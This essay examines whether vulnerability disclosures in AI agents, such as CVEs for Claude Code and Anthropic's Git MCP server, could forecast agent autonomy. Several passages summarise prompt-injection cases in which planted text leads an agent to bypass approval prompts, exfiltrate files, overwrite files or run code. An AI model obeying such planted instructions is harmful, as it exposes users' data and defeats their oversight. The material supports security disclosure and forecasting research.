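# Vulnerability Disclosures as a Leading Indicator of AI Agent Autonomy

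## What would it mean for vulnerability disclosures to signal agent autonomy?

A vulnerability disclosure is the publication of a security flaw in a public record, usually with a description, a severity score and the version that repairs it. Vendors and security researchers have published these notices for decades and now publish them for AI agents, which can run code, call online services and send messages as well as produce text. The notices exist so that users can protect themselves, but they may also indicate how far people let agents act on their own. An agent with access to files, accounts and payments gives attackers more to gain than a chatbot does, and gives researchers more to examine, so the number and type of published flaws could plausibly change as people give agents more access and supervise them less. If the disclosures appeared early enough, forecasters could use them to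 anticipate changes in agent autonomy.

### Capability, privilege and deployed autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. For practical purposes, it defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling services or sending messages. This definition covers both a customer service bot that looks up orders and a program that works overnight on a developer's machine, regardless of how closely anyone supervises them.

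A coding agent on a developer's computer has the capability to delete a folder if its model can work out how and issue the right command. A test can establish this even if no one lets the model delete folders in use. The agent has the privilege if the developer's settings allow it to delete files in that folder. Privilege covers whatever an agent has permission to reach and change, such as files, credentials, accounts or payments. If the agent deletes the folder without stopping for approval, it shows deployed autonomy, which is how far an agent in real use acts without a person approving or directing each step.

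Capability, privilege and autonomy can each change without the others. A new model may make an agent more capable while the developer still reviews every command. If the developer then gives the agent the password to a company server and keeps reviewing, the agent gains privilege but no autonomy. If the developer instead turns off the approval prompts on a test machine that holds nothing of value, the agent gains autonomy but no privilege.

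*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. It illustrates them all with the same agent, tools and request for a research report. An operator (level 1) plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, perhaps by summarising a document the user has opened. A collaborator (level 2) divides a shared plan with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant (level 3) no longer takes over any of the work; the agent makes the plan, carries it out and asks the user for opinions and corrections. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer (level 5) can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

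Because the model and tools stay fixed from level 1 to level 5, the essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It also separates autonomy from "agency", its term for an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions. Agency depends on the tools available to the agent, which makes it similar to privilege. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

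The scale fits this question, but it describes how a developer designs an agent, and users also influence how autonomously it runs. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but a user can switch to full auto-approve. One version of one product can therefore cover much of the scale, depending on the user. Because deployed autonomy depends on how an agent is used, and a vulnerability notice describes a product and its affected versions, any link between the two has to account for that difference.

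### How a flaw reaches the public record

When Claude Code starts in an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether the user trusts the files there. In 2025 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found that code from the folder could run before the user answered. The researchers reported the flaw to Anthropic privately on 3 September. Private reporting gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, and Anthropic had a fix in place by 22 September. The flaw became public on 3 October as CVE-2025-59536.

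The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is an international public list of known vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier. The programme that runs it authorises other organisations to assign CVEs. Many are vendors, who assign them for their own products; others are open-source foundations, research groups, companies that run bug bounties and national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gives the first opportunity to assign a CVE to the authority with the closest claim to the product, often its vendor. If a flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another authority to assign the CVE. Products that share the same faulty code share one CVE, while separate flaws that a vendor could fix independently should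 each have their own. A CVE count is therefore roughly a count of faults to repair, and gives little indication of how many agents had them.

In this case the numbering authority was GitHub, where Anthropic publishes notices about Claude Code. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes the usual process, in which a project's maintainer opens a private draft advisory, discusses the flaw with the person who reported it, develops a fix in a private copy of the code and publishes the advisory once the fix is out. The maintainer may also request a CVE from GitHub during this process. If GitHub agrees, it reserves a number, then publishes the CVE details after the advisory becomes public. The CVE Program's entry, *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), shows that GitHub reserved the number on 17 September, five days before the fix and more than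 two weeks before outsiders could look it up.

Each GitHub advisory has its own identifier, beginning with GHSA, whether or not it also has a CVE. GitHub keeps these advisories in a database with entries from other sources. Its staff review some entries for validity, while others come automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database without review. A third group covers malicious packages, which are attacks in themselves rather than flaws in a product. Counts of "GitHub advisories" can easily differ depending on which groups they include.

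An earlier report from the same researchers shows what the choice of list can do. Claude Code's startup question did not make clear that a "yes" would let it execute files in the folder with no further confirmation. Anthropic reworded the warning and published a GitHub advisory. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) lists this flaw under its GitHub identifier alone, so a tally of CVEs would leave it out. Check Point Research gives dates for both flaws and for another that it reported in October:

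| Flaw in Claude Code | Reported | Fixed | First public notice | Days from report to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup warning unclear about what the user was accepting | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 (GitHub advisory) | 39 |
| Project code could run before the user consented | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 (CVE) | 30 |
| Exposure of the user's secret access key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 (CVE) | 85 |

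The researchers published their full account of all three on 25 February 2026, nearly five months after the CVE for the consent flaw. Each disclosure has several defensible dates, and the day someone first noticed the problem is often not one of them.

Published flaws usually carry a severity score and a type. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and combines factors such as the access an attacker needs and the damage possible. In the standard bands, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those above that are critical, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a regularly updated chart of the CVE list from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. The consent flaw scored 8.7. One component of the score, "privileges required", is easy to misread. It measures the access an attacker must already hold before the attack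 begins, as CERT/CC's *Privileges Required* explains. The consent flaw has the value "none", which makes it more serious but does not indicate what Claude Code itself had permission to touch.

The type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of weakness types. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* contains 944 of them. The unclear warning and the consent flaw are both labelled CWE-94, code injection, which also applies to software with no AI in it. The catalogue does have AI-specific types. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Searching the record only for AI-specific types would miss both of these Claude Code flaws.

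### What counts as a flaw in an agent

The CVE rules define vulnerabilities to include both weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to do damage and conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy clause matters a great deal for agents, because a user's right to approve an action is a policy, and so is a list of files the agent must not open. Two more Claude Code entries in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, show the difference between autonomy and privilege. *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), which scores 7.1, describes a built-in list of commands that needed no approval. The list was too generous, so an attacker could bypass the confirmation prompt to read a file and send its contents elsewhere. That flaw concerns autonomy, because the agent took a step that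 a person should have approved. *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), which scores 2.3, describes a failure of limits on privilege, in which the agent did not fully enforce a user's rule against opening a particular file.

A user who deliberately turns off approval prompts creates no such entry. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented, non-default setting chosen by an authorised user should not. The plainest form of rising deployed autonomy, in which people stop approving each action, therefore leaves no direct trace in the record. It could even reduce the number of disclosures, since an agent that never asks for approval has no approval step for a researcher to bypass. Disclosures can reflect autonomy only indirectly, through the defaults vendors ship, the controls they build around new permissions and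 the attention researchers give to widely used products.

AI is also used to find vulnerabilities, and this has little to do with how autonomous agents are in ordinary use. Epoch AI counts 5,650 new CVEs in April 2026 and 17,004 in October, across all kinds of software. A large jump in reports coincided with the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described as able to discover vulnerabilities autonomously. Such tools can search agents for flaws as readily as they search browsers. This increases search effort, meaning the human and machine work spent looking for flaws in a product, so the number of flaws reported in agents can rise even if people supervise agents as closely as before.

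Harm done by agents is separate from disclosed vulnerabilities. An agent that misreads a request and wipes a customer database does damage without an attacker, and possibly without a flaw that a numbering authority would recognise. A serious flaw can also be disclosed without any known harm. On the day the consent flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the CVE Program's entry that rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" and its known exploitation as "none". Incident counts may also be a useful indicator of autonomy, but adding them to disclosure counts would mix damage that happened with damage that somebody prevented.

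### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The idea of a leading indicator comes from the study of business cycles, where Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled the first modern list in the 1930s. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, took over the official US indexes in 1995, and its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts economic series by when they move. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, measure current activity and so define the cycle. Leading indicators tend to turn before the cycle does, and lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, tend to turn after it. Housing permits are a leading indicator because a builder needs one before hiring anyone or buying materials, and construction, according to the open textbook library LibreTexts, typically moves ahead of most other activity.

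The Conference Board's handbook warns that leading indicators mean more when read alongside the other kinds of indicator. Building permits are informative because economists can compare them with decades of employment and production figures to see how often permits turned first, and how far ahead. The handbook also addresses publication delay, which matters because an indicator that leads by two months gives no warning if it takes two months to appear. Until a revision in 2001, the Board's composite indexes usually reflected data that were two months old at publication. The revised procedure made them at least two weeks more current.

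### The claim in three parts

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* includes a short version of the hypothesis, which is that agents with more autonomy have more possible attack surfaces, such as stored passwords. The essay cites earlier work for this claim and does not measure it. Even if the claim is right, more attack surfaces would not necessarily lead to more published vulnerabilities, or to publication early enough to be useful. Disclosures are a leading indicator only if they rise and fall with deployed autonomy, change before it does, and give forecasters information they don't already have. The evidence could support any one of these conditions and undercut the others.

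A rising total is weak evidence that disclosures track autonomy. If twice as many people used coding agents and each supervised them as closely as before, more researchers would probably look for flaws and the count might well double, even though deployed autonomy per user had not changed. A fair comparison would adjust for the number of products, the number of users and the search effort, or might look instead at the mix of flaws, such as the share that involve a skipped approval or access to credentials. It would also need to separate privilege from autonomy, since disclosures could closely track the permissions that vendors build into agents and still be a poor guide to whether anyone is supervising the agents.

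Judging the timing of disclosures requires a dated series for deployed autonomy, the counterpart of employment and production in the economic case. If a vendor adds a new permission in January, researchers publish flaws in it in March and most users switch it on in June, disclosures lead by three months. If researchers only examine the feature once it is popular, disclosures of the same flaws lag. Both sequences are plausible, and the order could differ between products. Forecasters can use a notice only once it is public, so the one to three months between report and notice for the Claude Code flaws would have to be subtracted from any lead measured from the date of the report.

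Disclosure counts add information if they improve forecasts that already use the other available evidence. Suppose two forecasters predict what share of coding sessions will run without manual approval six months from now. Both have the product announcements, the capability tests and any usage figures vendors have released, but only one has the disclosure counts. If that forecaster's errors are no smaller over many predictions, the counts are redundant, even if they track autonomy closely. Improving the forecast is harder where a vendor publishes its own measurements, as Anthropic did in a study that appeared on 18 February 2026 and included data from that year. But the study covers only one provider's traffic, as the company acknowledges, and disclosures are most likely to be useful for agents whose makers release no such figures or cannot see how people run them.

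## Why might disclosures rise when agents are given more access?

An agent that can only read web pages may come across an attacker's instructions, but it cannot carry out most of them. If its developer adds a tool for sending email, those instructions could make it forward the user's private messages to a stranger. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study of 177,436 public agent tools, Stein (2026) explains that access to the open web makes an agent more likely to encounter malicious text, and that the agent can act on that text only if it has tools to do so. Each new tool, credential or integration can therefore give untrusted input another way to trigger a powerful action, and can increase the resulting damage. If developers keep making mistakes at about the same rate, agents with more access should contain more flaws for researchers to publish.

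Agents' access has grown quickly. Stein separates tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Judging by downloads, action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. All the tools in the study use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, even if it runs on the user's own laptop.

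### The attack surface metric

The theory behind this argument is older than AI agents. Manadhata and Wing (2005), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, set out to compare versions of a software system by how likely an attack on each was to succeed. They considered three kinds of resource that an attacker can use: methods, which are functions that take in or send out data; channels, such as network connections; and data, such as files that the system reads. In a journal article of the same name, Manadhata and Wing (2011) weight each resource by a ratio:

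contribution to the attack surface = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to call it. Its contribution to the attack surface is the damage potential divided by the effort. The attack surface consists of three totals, one each for methods, channels and data. Suppose a method's privileges score 10 and anyone can call it, for an effort of 1. It contributes 10. If the developer requires an administrator's login, with an effort of 5, it contributes only 2.

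More access enlarges an agent's attack surface. Each new tool gives attackers another possible target, and a credential with wider powers increases the damage they could do through every tool that uses it. Prompt injection takes little effort because the attacker doesn't need an account on the user's machine, only a way to place text where the agent will read it.

MCP servers can often do a lot of damage and take little effort to attack. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentBound* that many run in the agent's process tree and inherit its privileges on the computer, with no isolation. Android, by contrast, checks an app's permissions while the app runs. He, Patel and Wang (2026) add in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* that the protocol encourages developers to offer powerful operations as callable tools, which gives untrusted input many chances to reach them. They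 suggest that this privileged access may also explain the high severity of the MCP flaws they collected.

The sum treats tools as independent, but an agent can use one after another. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Neither is malicious, but together they can leak a document. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Five tools make 10 pairs, and ten make 45.

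Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built a scanner that looks for such combinations within a single server. Across 10,121 servers, it reported 27,123 suspected flaws, 31% of which needed more than one tool. The researchers tested 150 of the reports by hand and reproduced 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved a chain of tools. This sample suggests that most of the reported combinations are real, but the 31% is a share of the scanner's reports, not an estimate of how common these flaws are.

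Other combinations arise only when a user connects several servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) searched 1,360 servers for tools that could support an attack in which an agent takes in outside text, reads private data and sends that data away. It found at least one such tool in 370 servers, but only two servers had all three capabilities. A user who installs several of the others may create a dangerous agent from parts that work as designed. CVEs are issued for vulnerable products, so this kind of added access may never lead to one.

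The theory also does not establish that more access leads to more flaws, which the indicator depends on. Manadhata and Wing proposed their metric as an alternative to counting bugs or vulnerability reports, not as a way to predict them. A system with a large attack surface could have few flaws if its programmers were careful. Whether flaws increase with access depends on the rate of mistakes per tool, which could fall as developers gain experience with agents or rise as they hurry to release new features.

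### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is the program that most software developers use to record changes to their code, and a project's recorded history is its repository. Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets an agent work with repositories. In December 2025 three flaws in it became public, each in a different part of its access:

- The tool for creating a repository accepted any location on the computer that the server could reach. The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), gives it a severity of 6.5.
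- A setting was supposed to confine the agent to one repository, but the server did not enforce it. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists the severity as 6.4.
- Two tools passed instructions to Git without checking them, which let an attacker overwrite files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 6.3.

An attacker could exploit all three flaws through prompt injection, according to *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, the security company that reported them. The attacker would only need to influence a project's documentation or a web page that the agent read. The attacker could do more if the agent had other tools. With the Git server alone, an attacker could delete files or load their contents into the model's context. If the agent could also write files, through another MCP server or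 its code editor, the attacker could run code on the machine.

The severity scores reflect the importance of access. CVSS 4.0 rates damage to the flawed product separately from damage to the systems around it. The repository-creation flaw is rated "none" for damage to the server itself and "high" for damage to other systems, so its severity comes from what the server could reach. The scores are still only medium, whereas He and colleagues class all three flaws as critical. A count of "critical" agent flaws could therefore depend on the source, even for the same list of flaws.

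Anthropic fixed the repository-creation flaw by removing the tool, since the server was meant only for existing repositories. The flaw resulted directly from a permission the product did not need.

A Cyata researcher who was working with MCP noticed the first problem while reading the official servers' code to understand them. Cyata reported two problems on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that do not call for action. On 6 July the team submitted further findings, including the route to running code. Anthropic reopened the report on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. If the team had given up in June, the server would have had the same access and the same flaws, but perhaps no CVEs. A fourth flaw, in the tool that selects files to record, followed on 25 February 2026, as MITRE's *mcp-server-git* (2026) shows. The server already had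 that tool when Cyata examined it, so the count rose again without any new access.

### A model of the count

The steps between access and a published count fit a simple model:

expected disclosures = reachable flaws × chance of discovery × chance of publication

A reachable flaw is a mistake in released code that an attacker's input can get to. The chance of discovery is the probability that someone willing to report the flaw finds it within a given period. The chance of publication is the probability that the flaw, once found, gets a public record in the same period.

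In an invented example, agents contain 100 reachable flaws, researchers find 20% of them in a year, and half of those reach the public record, so the expected count is 10 disclosures. The next year, vendors add tools and the number of reachable flaws rises to 150. Better search methods raise the chance of discovery to 40%, while a backlog of reports cuts the chance of publication to 40%. The expected count is now 24, or 2.4 times as high (1.5 × 2 × 0.8).

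| Invented scenario | Reachable flaws | Chance of discovery | Chance of publication | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Second year, with more access | 150 | 40% | 40% | 24 |
| Second year, with no more access | 100 | 60% | 40% | 24 |

The extra access alone would have raised the count from 10 to 15. In the last row, the count reaches 24 with no extra access because researchers find three times as large a share of the flaws. Someone with only the totals cannot tell the two versions of the second year apart.

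In the model, access directly affects only the number of reachable flaws. It may indirectly affect the chances that a flaw is discovered and published, since a powerful agent is a more interesting target and a vendor may take a report more seriously once it involves running code. But those chances also change for reasons unrelated to access, such as growth in search effort.

Disclosures also depend on the access a product supports, whether or not anyone uses it. If a million people connect mcp-server-git to their agents, each of those agents gains access, but the server's code contains the same flaws as before. Letting the agents run Git commands without approval doesn't add flaws to the code either. For disclosures to reflect deployed autonomy, vendors would have to add access mainly where they expect people to let agents use it unsupervised. That is plausible for a tool that works through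 a long list of tasks overnight, but less so for one that drafts a payment for a person to confirm.

The number of users matters mainly because people search harder for flaws in popular products. Researchers get more recognition, and sometimes larger rewards, for finding these flaws, and attackers have more reason to look for them. A popular product may also have staff who answer reports and publish advisories. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied flaws in open-source MCP servers and found that maintainers generally responded slowly and inadequately.

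Discovery and publication can raise the number of disclosures even when agents' access doesn't change. In July 2026, Nicolás Padilla, an independent researcher, used a purpose-built tool to test 414 MCP servers on the public internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports 68 flaws that merited disclosure. Nineteen were public at the time of writing, and the other 49 were under embargo to give owners time to respond. One person's project could thus add 68 entries to the record, and most would appear on dates set by a 90-day embargo, regardless of changes in agents' access.

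Zha and colleagues' results suggest an even larger reserve of unpublished flaws. Their scanner produced more than 27,000 reports of suspected flaws, while He and colleagues could confirm only 24 MCP vulnerabilities in the CVE list up to February 2026. The two figures cover different software and different standards of proof, but the gap is so wide that a modest increase in searching or publishing could outweigh the effect of a real change in access. Confirmed flaws can also go unpublished. Zha and colleagues reported one in a widely used browser-automation server and were told that it was out of scope, yet the unsafe behaviour was later patched.

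If vendors fix the flaws that researchers find, disclosures should respond more to newly added access than to total access. In the example, researchers find 20 of the 100 flaws in the first year. If vendors fix those and add no new tools, 80 flaws remain for the second year and 64 for the third. With the chances of discovery and publication unchanged, expected disclosures fall from 10 to 8 to 6.4, even though the agents keep all of their access. A falling count may therefore mean only that vendors have stopped adding tools.

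### Which events could disclosures precede?

Researchers usually need released code, or at least a public draft of it, to find a flaw. Disclosures therefore come after the vendor decides to give an agent new access, and usually after the release too. Disclosures can still come early in a product's life, because a researcher needs only one copy to examine, while wide adoption may take years.

The Git server shows how long the delay can be. It was first released on 21 November 2024, according to the package listing piwheels' *mcp-server-git*. Cyata made its first report 215 days later, and the three CVEs were published 176 days after that, on 17 December 2025, about 13 months after the first release. The 176 days from report to publication far exceeded the 30 to 85 days for the Claude Code flaws.

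People were already using the server by then. ecosyste.ms' *mcp-server-git*, a page of package statistics, shows 48,792 downloads in the month to about 2 October 2025, eleven weeks before the CVEs. Downloads include repeat and automated installations, so the number of users was probably lower. The server's own description, on PyPI's *mcp-server-git* page, still called it a product in early development. The disclosures came too late to signal that developers had begun to give agents access to Git, but they could have come before more cautious users did so.

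Whether disclosures lead adoption depends on two intervals:

lead = time from release to wide adoption − time from release to publication

If disclosures took 13 months to be published, as with the Git server, a forecaster would have 11 months' warning about a tool that took two years to become common. For a tool that became common in six months, the disclosures would arrive seven months late. Both adoption times are invented, but they illustrate why disclosures could be a leading indicator for business software, which companies often test at length, and a lagging one for a consumer agent that spreads within weeks. Faster discovery would lengthen the lead. Some deployments end too soon for any warning. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, long before a 90-day embargo could expire.

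Disclosures could plausibly come before a company decides to allow a new type of agent on its network, before a mass-market product adopts a feature from a specialist tool, or before most users switch on a permission that early adopters already use. They cannot come before the design decision, and they will rarely come before first use, because early users and researchers get the code at about the same time. They are also not a reliable signal of changes that need no new code, such as users turning off approval prompts that have been optional for a year.

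A disclosure can also appear after the access it describes has been removed. Anthropic removed the repository-creation tool in the version released on 25 September 2025, and the CVE appeared 83 days later. A forecaster who took the CVE as a sign of growing access would have been wrong about that tool, because its access had been withdrawn. Publicity about a flaw may also reduce access, if it persuades users to disconnect a server or to approve its actions one at a time.

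Product releases can be an earlier signal than disclosures. Stein argues that published MCP tools can foreshadow wider use, citing an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its product four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. If a flaw in the unofficial server had taken as long to become public as those in mcp-server-git, it would have been published on 31 December 2025, after both companies had launched their tools. A forecaster watching new releases would have seen the server more than a year earlier.

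## Did disclosure counts follow use in earlier software?

The public record of flaws in agents is short, so forecasters have had few chances to see whether disclosures or adoption changed first. The records for operating systems, browsers and web servers are much longer, and researchers have dated flaws in them back to the 1990s. In a few cases, they have also compared the counts with estimates of the product's monthly users.

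### Models based on the number of users

A vulnerability discovery model is an equation for the number of flaws that people will have found in a product by a given point. Most of these models depend on the time since release. Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya of Colorado State University developed one that depends on use instead. Malaiya, in *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, assumes that search effort grows with the installed base and estimates the effort as:

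E = Σ (Uᵢ × Pᵢ)

Uᵢ is the number of internet users in month i, Pᵢ is the product's share of them, and the sum covers every month so far. The unit is the user-month, so a million people who use a product for a year contribute 12 million. A second equation converts effort into flaws:

y = B(1 − e^(−λE))

Here y is the number of flaws found so far, B is the number that will ever be found, and λ is the rate at which use brings them to light. For Windows 98, the best fit has B at 37 and λ at 0.000505 per million user-months. The first billion user-months then produce about 15 flaws, the second about 9 and the third about 5. As a monthly rate, the model becomes:

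new flaws this month = λ × flaws remaining × users this month

This resembles the three-factor model of disclosures, with the number of users determining the chance that a flaw is found. If the number of users doubles, the number of new flaws found that month doubles too. Disclosures would therefore change at the same time as use and give no advance warning of it. Once few flaws remained, disclosures could fall while use was still growing.

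Alhazmi and Malaiya also have a time-based model, in which the number of new flaws each month is proportional to the number already found multiplied by the number remaining. The resulting curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Malaiya gives results for both models on two versions of Windows. A chi-square value below the critical value means the test found no significant mismatch between the curve and the data.

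| Product | Model based on | Flaws that will ever be found (B) | Chi-square | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 98 | Users | 37 | 3.5 | 45.0 |
| Windows 98 | Time | 38 | 7.4 | 60.5 |
| Windows NT 4.0 | Users | 108 | 15.1 | 42.6 |
| Windows NT 4.0 | Time | 136 | 35.6 | 103.0 |

All four curves fit, so these results do not show that user numbers explain anything that time alone does not. The test is also lenient because the curves describe running totals, and each month's total includes all earlier flaws.

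The predicted totals were too low. Malaiya later listed 84 known flaws for Windows 98 and 162 for the server version of NT 4.0. Differences in counting may explain some of the gap, but Malaiya also points to code that old and new versions of Windows shared. People examining Windows XP could find a flaw that was also in Windows 98, so the older product's count could rise even as its users left.

The same research group applied both models to two web servers, the open-source Apache and Microsoft's IIS. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment (2007) describes the first of these tests, by Woo, Alhazmi and Malaiya, and objects that a good fit is only a prerequisite for what matters most, predicting flaws that nobody has reported yet. Alhazmi and Malaiya (2006) tested predictions for Apache and IIS in *Measuring and Enhancing Prediction Capabilities of Vulnerability Discovery Models*,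 using two models based on time. In *Quantitative analyses of software vulnerabilities*, a later dissertation from the group, Joh reports good fits and "reasonable" predictions for both kinds of model on web servers and browsers.

*A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013), an independent study, tested models on browser flaws and concluded that some "should be rejected outright". It found that a straight line worked best for young browsers. AI agents are also young, which is a reason to distrust complex curves fitted to their first few years of disclosures.

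A forecaster who wanted to estimate use from disclosures would have to run the model backwards, and the answer would depend heavily on B, which nobody knows while people are still finding flaws. With the same λ, 30 known flaws in Windows 98 imply about 3.3 billion user-months if B is 37, but about 0.9 billion if B is 84.

### The wait for the first flaw

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that security flaws depart from the pattern software engineers usually expect, in which people find bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular products and dated each flaw by its first public disclosure. A release had a "honeymoon" if the wait for its first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and second.

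In the sample, 62% of releases had a honeymoon, compared with the half or so expected by chance if flaws appeared at a constant rate. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and waits ranged from one day to more than three years. The first wait was typically 1.54 times as long as the second, or 1.8 times for major releases. The effect varied by year, and in 2004 only 49% of releases had a honeymoon.

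Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to unfamiliarity. People need time to learn how a product works before they can find its flaws, and what they learn from the first flaw may help them find the second. In 77% of cases the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so it was not an easy mistake in new code. Products that reused old code had shorter honeymoons, presumably because researchers already knew some of the code.

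Windows XP shows how long the rise can last. It had 28 reported flaws in its first year and 119 in a single year about six years after its release. By then it had more users and researchers knew it better, so the two counts cannot show how much each change contributed to the increase.

The 110-day figure is mildly encouraging for lead time. If a product took six months to become common, a typical first disclosure would arrive about ten weeks before that. But a single disclosure is weak evidence, and most of the lead would be gone by the time several had appeared. The figure is also probably too low for obscure products, because the sample consists of popular software and a release needs at least two published flaws before anyone can compare the waits. Even for Anthropic's Git server, which was not obscure, the first CVEs took about 13 months to appear.

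The honeymoon also makes growth in disclosures harder to interpret. These results suggest that a new product's disclosure count would start near zero and then accelerate even if its number of users stayed the same.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

A falling count could mean that people have stopped using a product or that researchers have found most of its flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs of the second explanation in the US government's vulnerability database. The main test covered the operating systems Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a reliable decline in the rate of flaw discovery as it aged. Rescorla then grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

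The four systems seemed to get slightly worse at first, and Rescorla suggests that wider deployment may have exposed them to more people looking for flaws. Later, as interest in a program fades, fewer people examine it, and the falling count of flaws found can look like an improvement in quality.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* reached a different result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. The study traced 140 flaws through the source code to find when each had entered. Of these, 87 were already there in May 1998, when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline was slow, since half of the old flaws that researchers eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to come to light.

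The total hardly fell, however. Ozment and Schechter list the flaws by the release in which they entered the code and the release in which they came to light. Adding up their figures gives two periods of roughly three and a half and four years:

| Flaws that came to light during | In code from before the study | In code added since | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
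| Releases 3.0 to 3.7 | 32 | 35 | 67 |

New code added flaws almost as fast as researchers found the old ones. Malaiya describes the same balance in Windows. If developers add code steadily and market share holds, the number of undiscovered flaws and the number of people looking for them stay about the same, and so does the number of disclosures. Four Windows releases together had about 45 flaws disclosed a year from 1998 to 2009.

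Ozment and Schechter could not measure search effort, because vulnerability reports do not record how many people looked or for how long. Some of the decline in old flaws could therefore reflect waning interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, partly measured labour at Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. The number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More effort may have produced more fixes, or the project may have assigned more people when more reports arrived.

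Later evidence favours slow depletion in at least some products. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still treats depletion as an open question. Its review of public records found that reports of severe flaws at least a decade old, in widely used code, were several times more common in 2026 than before. A product can therefore appear to be running out of flaws until people get a better way to search for them.

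### Exposure and privilege

User numbers cannot explain why some small programs had so many flaws. Malaiya lists 96 known flaws in Apache's 227,000 lines of code and 728 in Windows XP's 40 million, so Apache had about 23 times as many per line. Malaiya expects higher densities in web servers and browsers because more of their code handles input or output. Apache answers requests from strangers, whereas much of an operating system never handles outside input directly. The comparison is rough because the two products also differed in who wrote them and who could read the code.

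Ozment and Schechter compared releases of OpenBSD and found no significant correlation between the amount of code that changed in a release and the number of flaws it introduced, although they had only eight releases to compare. Release 2.4 stood out, with 14 flaws in about 420,000 new or altered lines, a density nearly four times that of the original code. Five of the 14 were in software that the release added for encrypting connections and exchanging keys.

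For agents, this suggests that a forecaster should pay more attention to what a new feature can reach than to how much code it adds. It does not establish that sensitive code contains more mistakes. Ozment and Schechter suspect that people looking for flaws paid extra attention to the new security functions, and note that adding such functions can increase the number of reportable flaws without making the code worse.

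### Which patterns should carry over to agents

The delay between release and disclosure should also occur with agents, though it may be shorter because many agents use the same protocol and similar components, so researchers who have studied one already know part of the next. Shared components should also weaken the link between a product's disclosure count and its own popularity, as they did for Windows 98.

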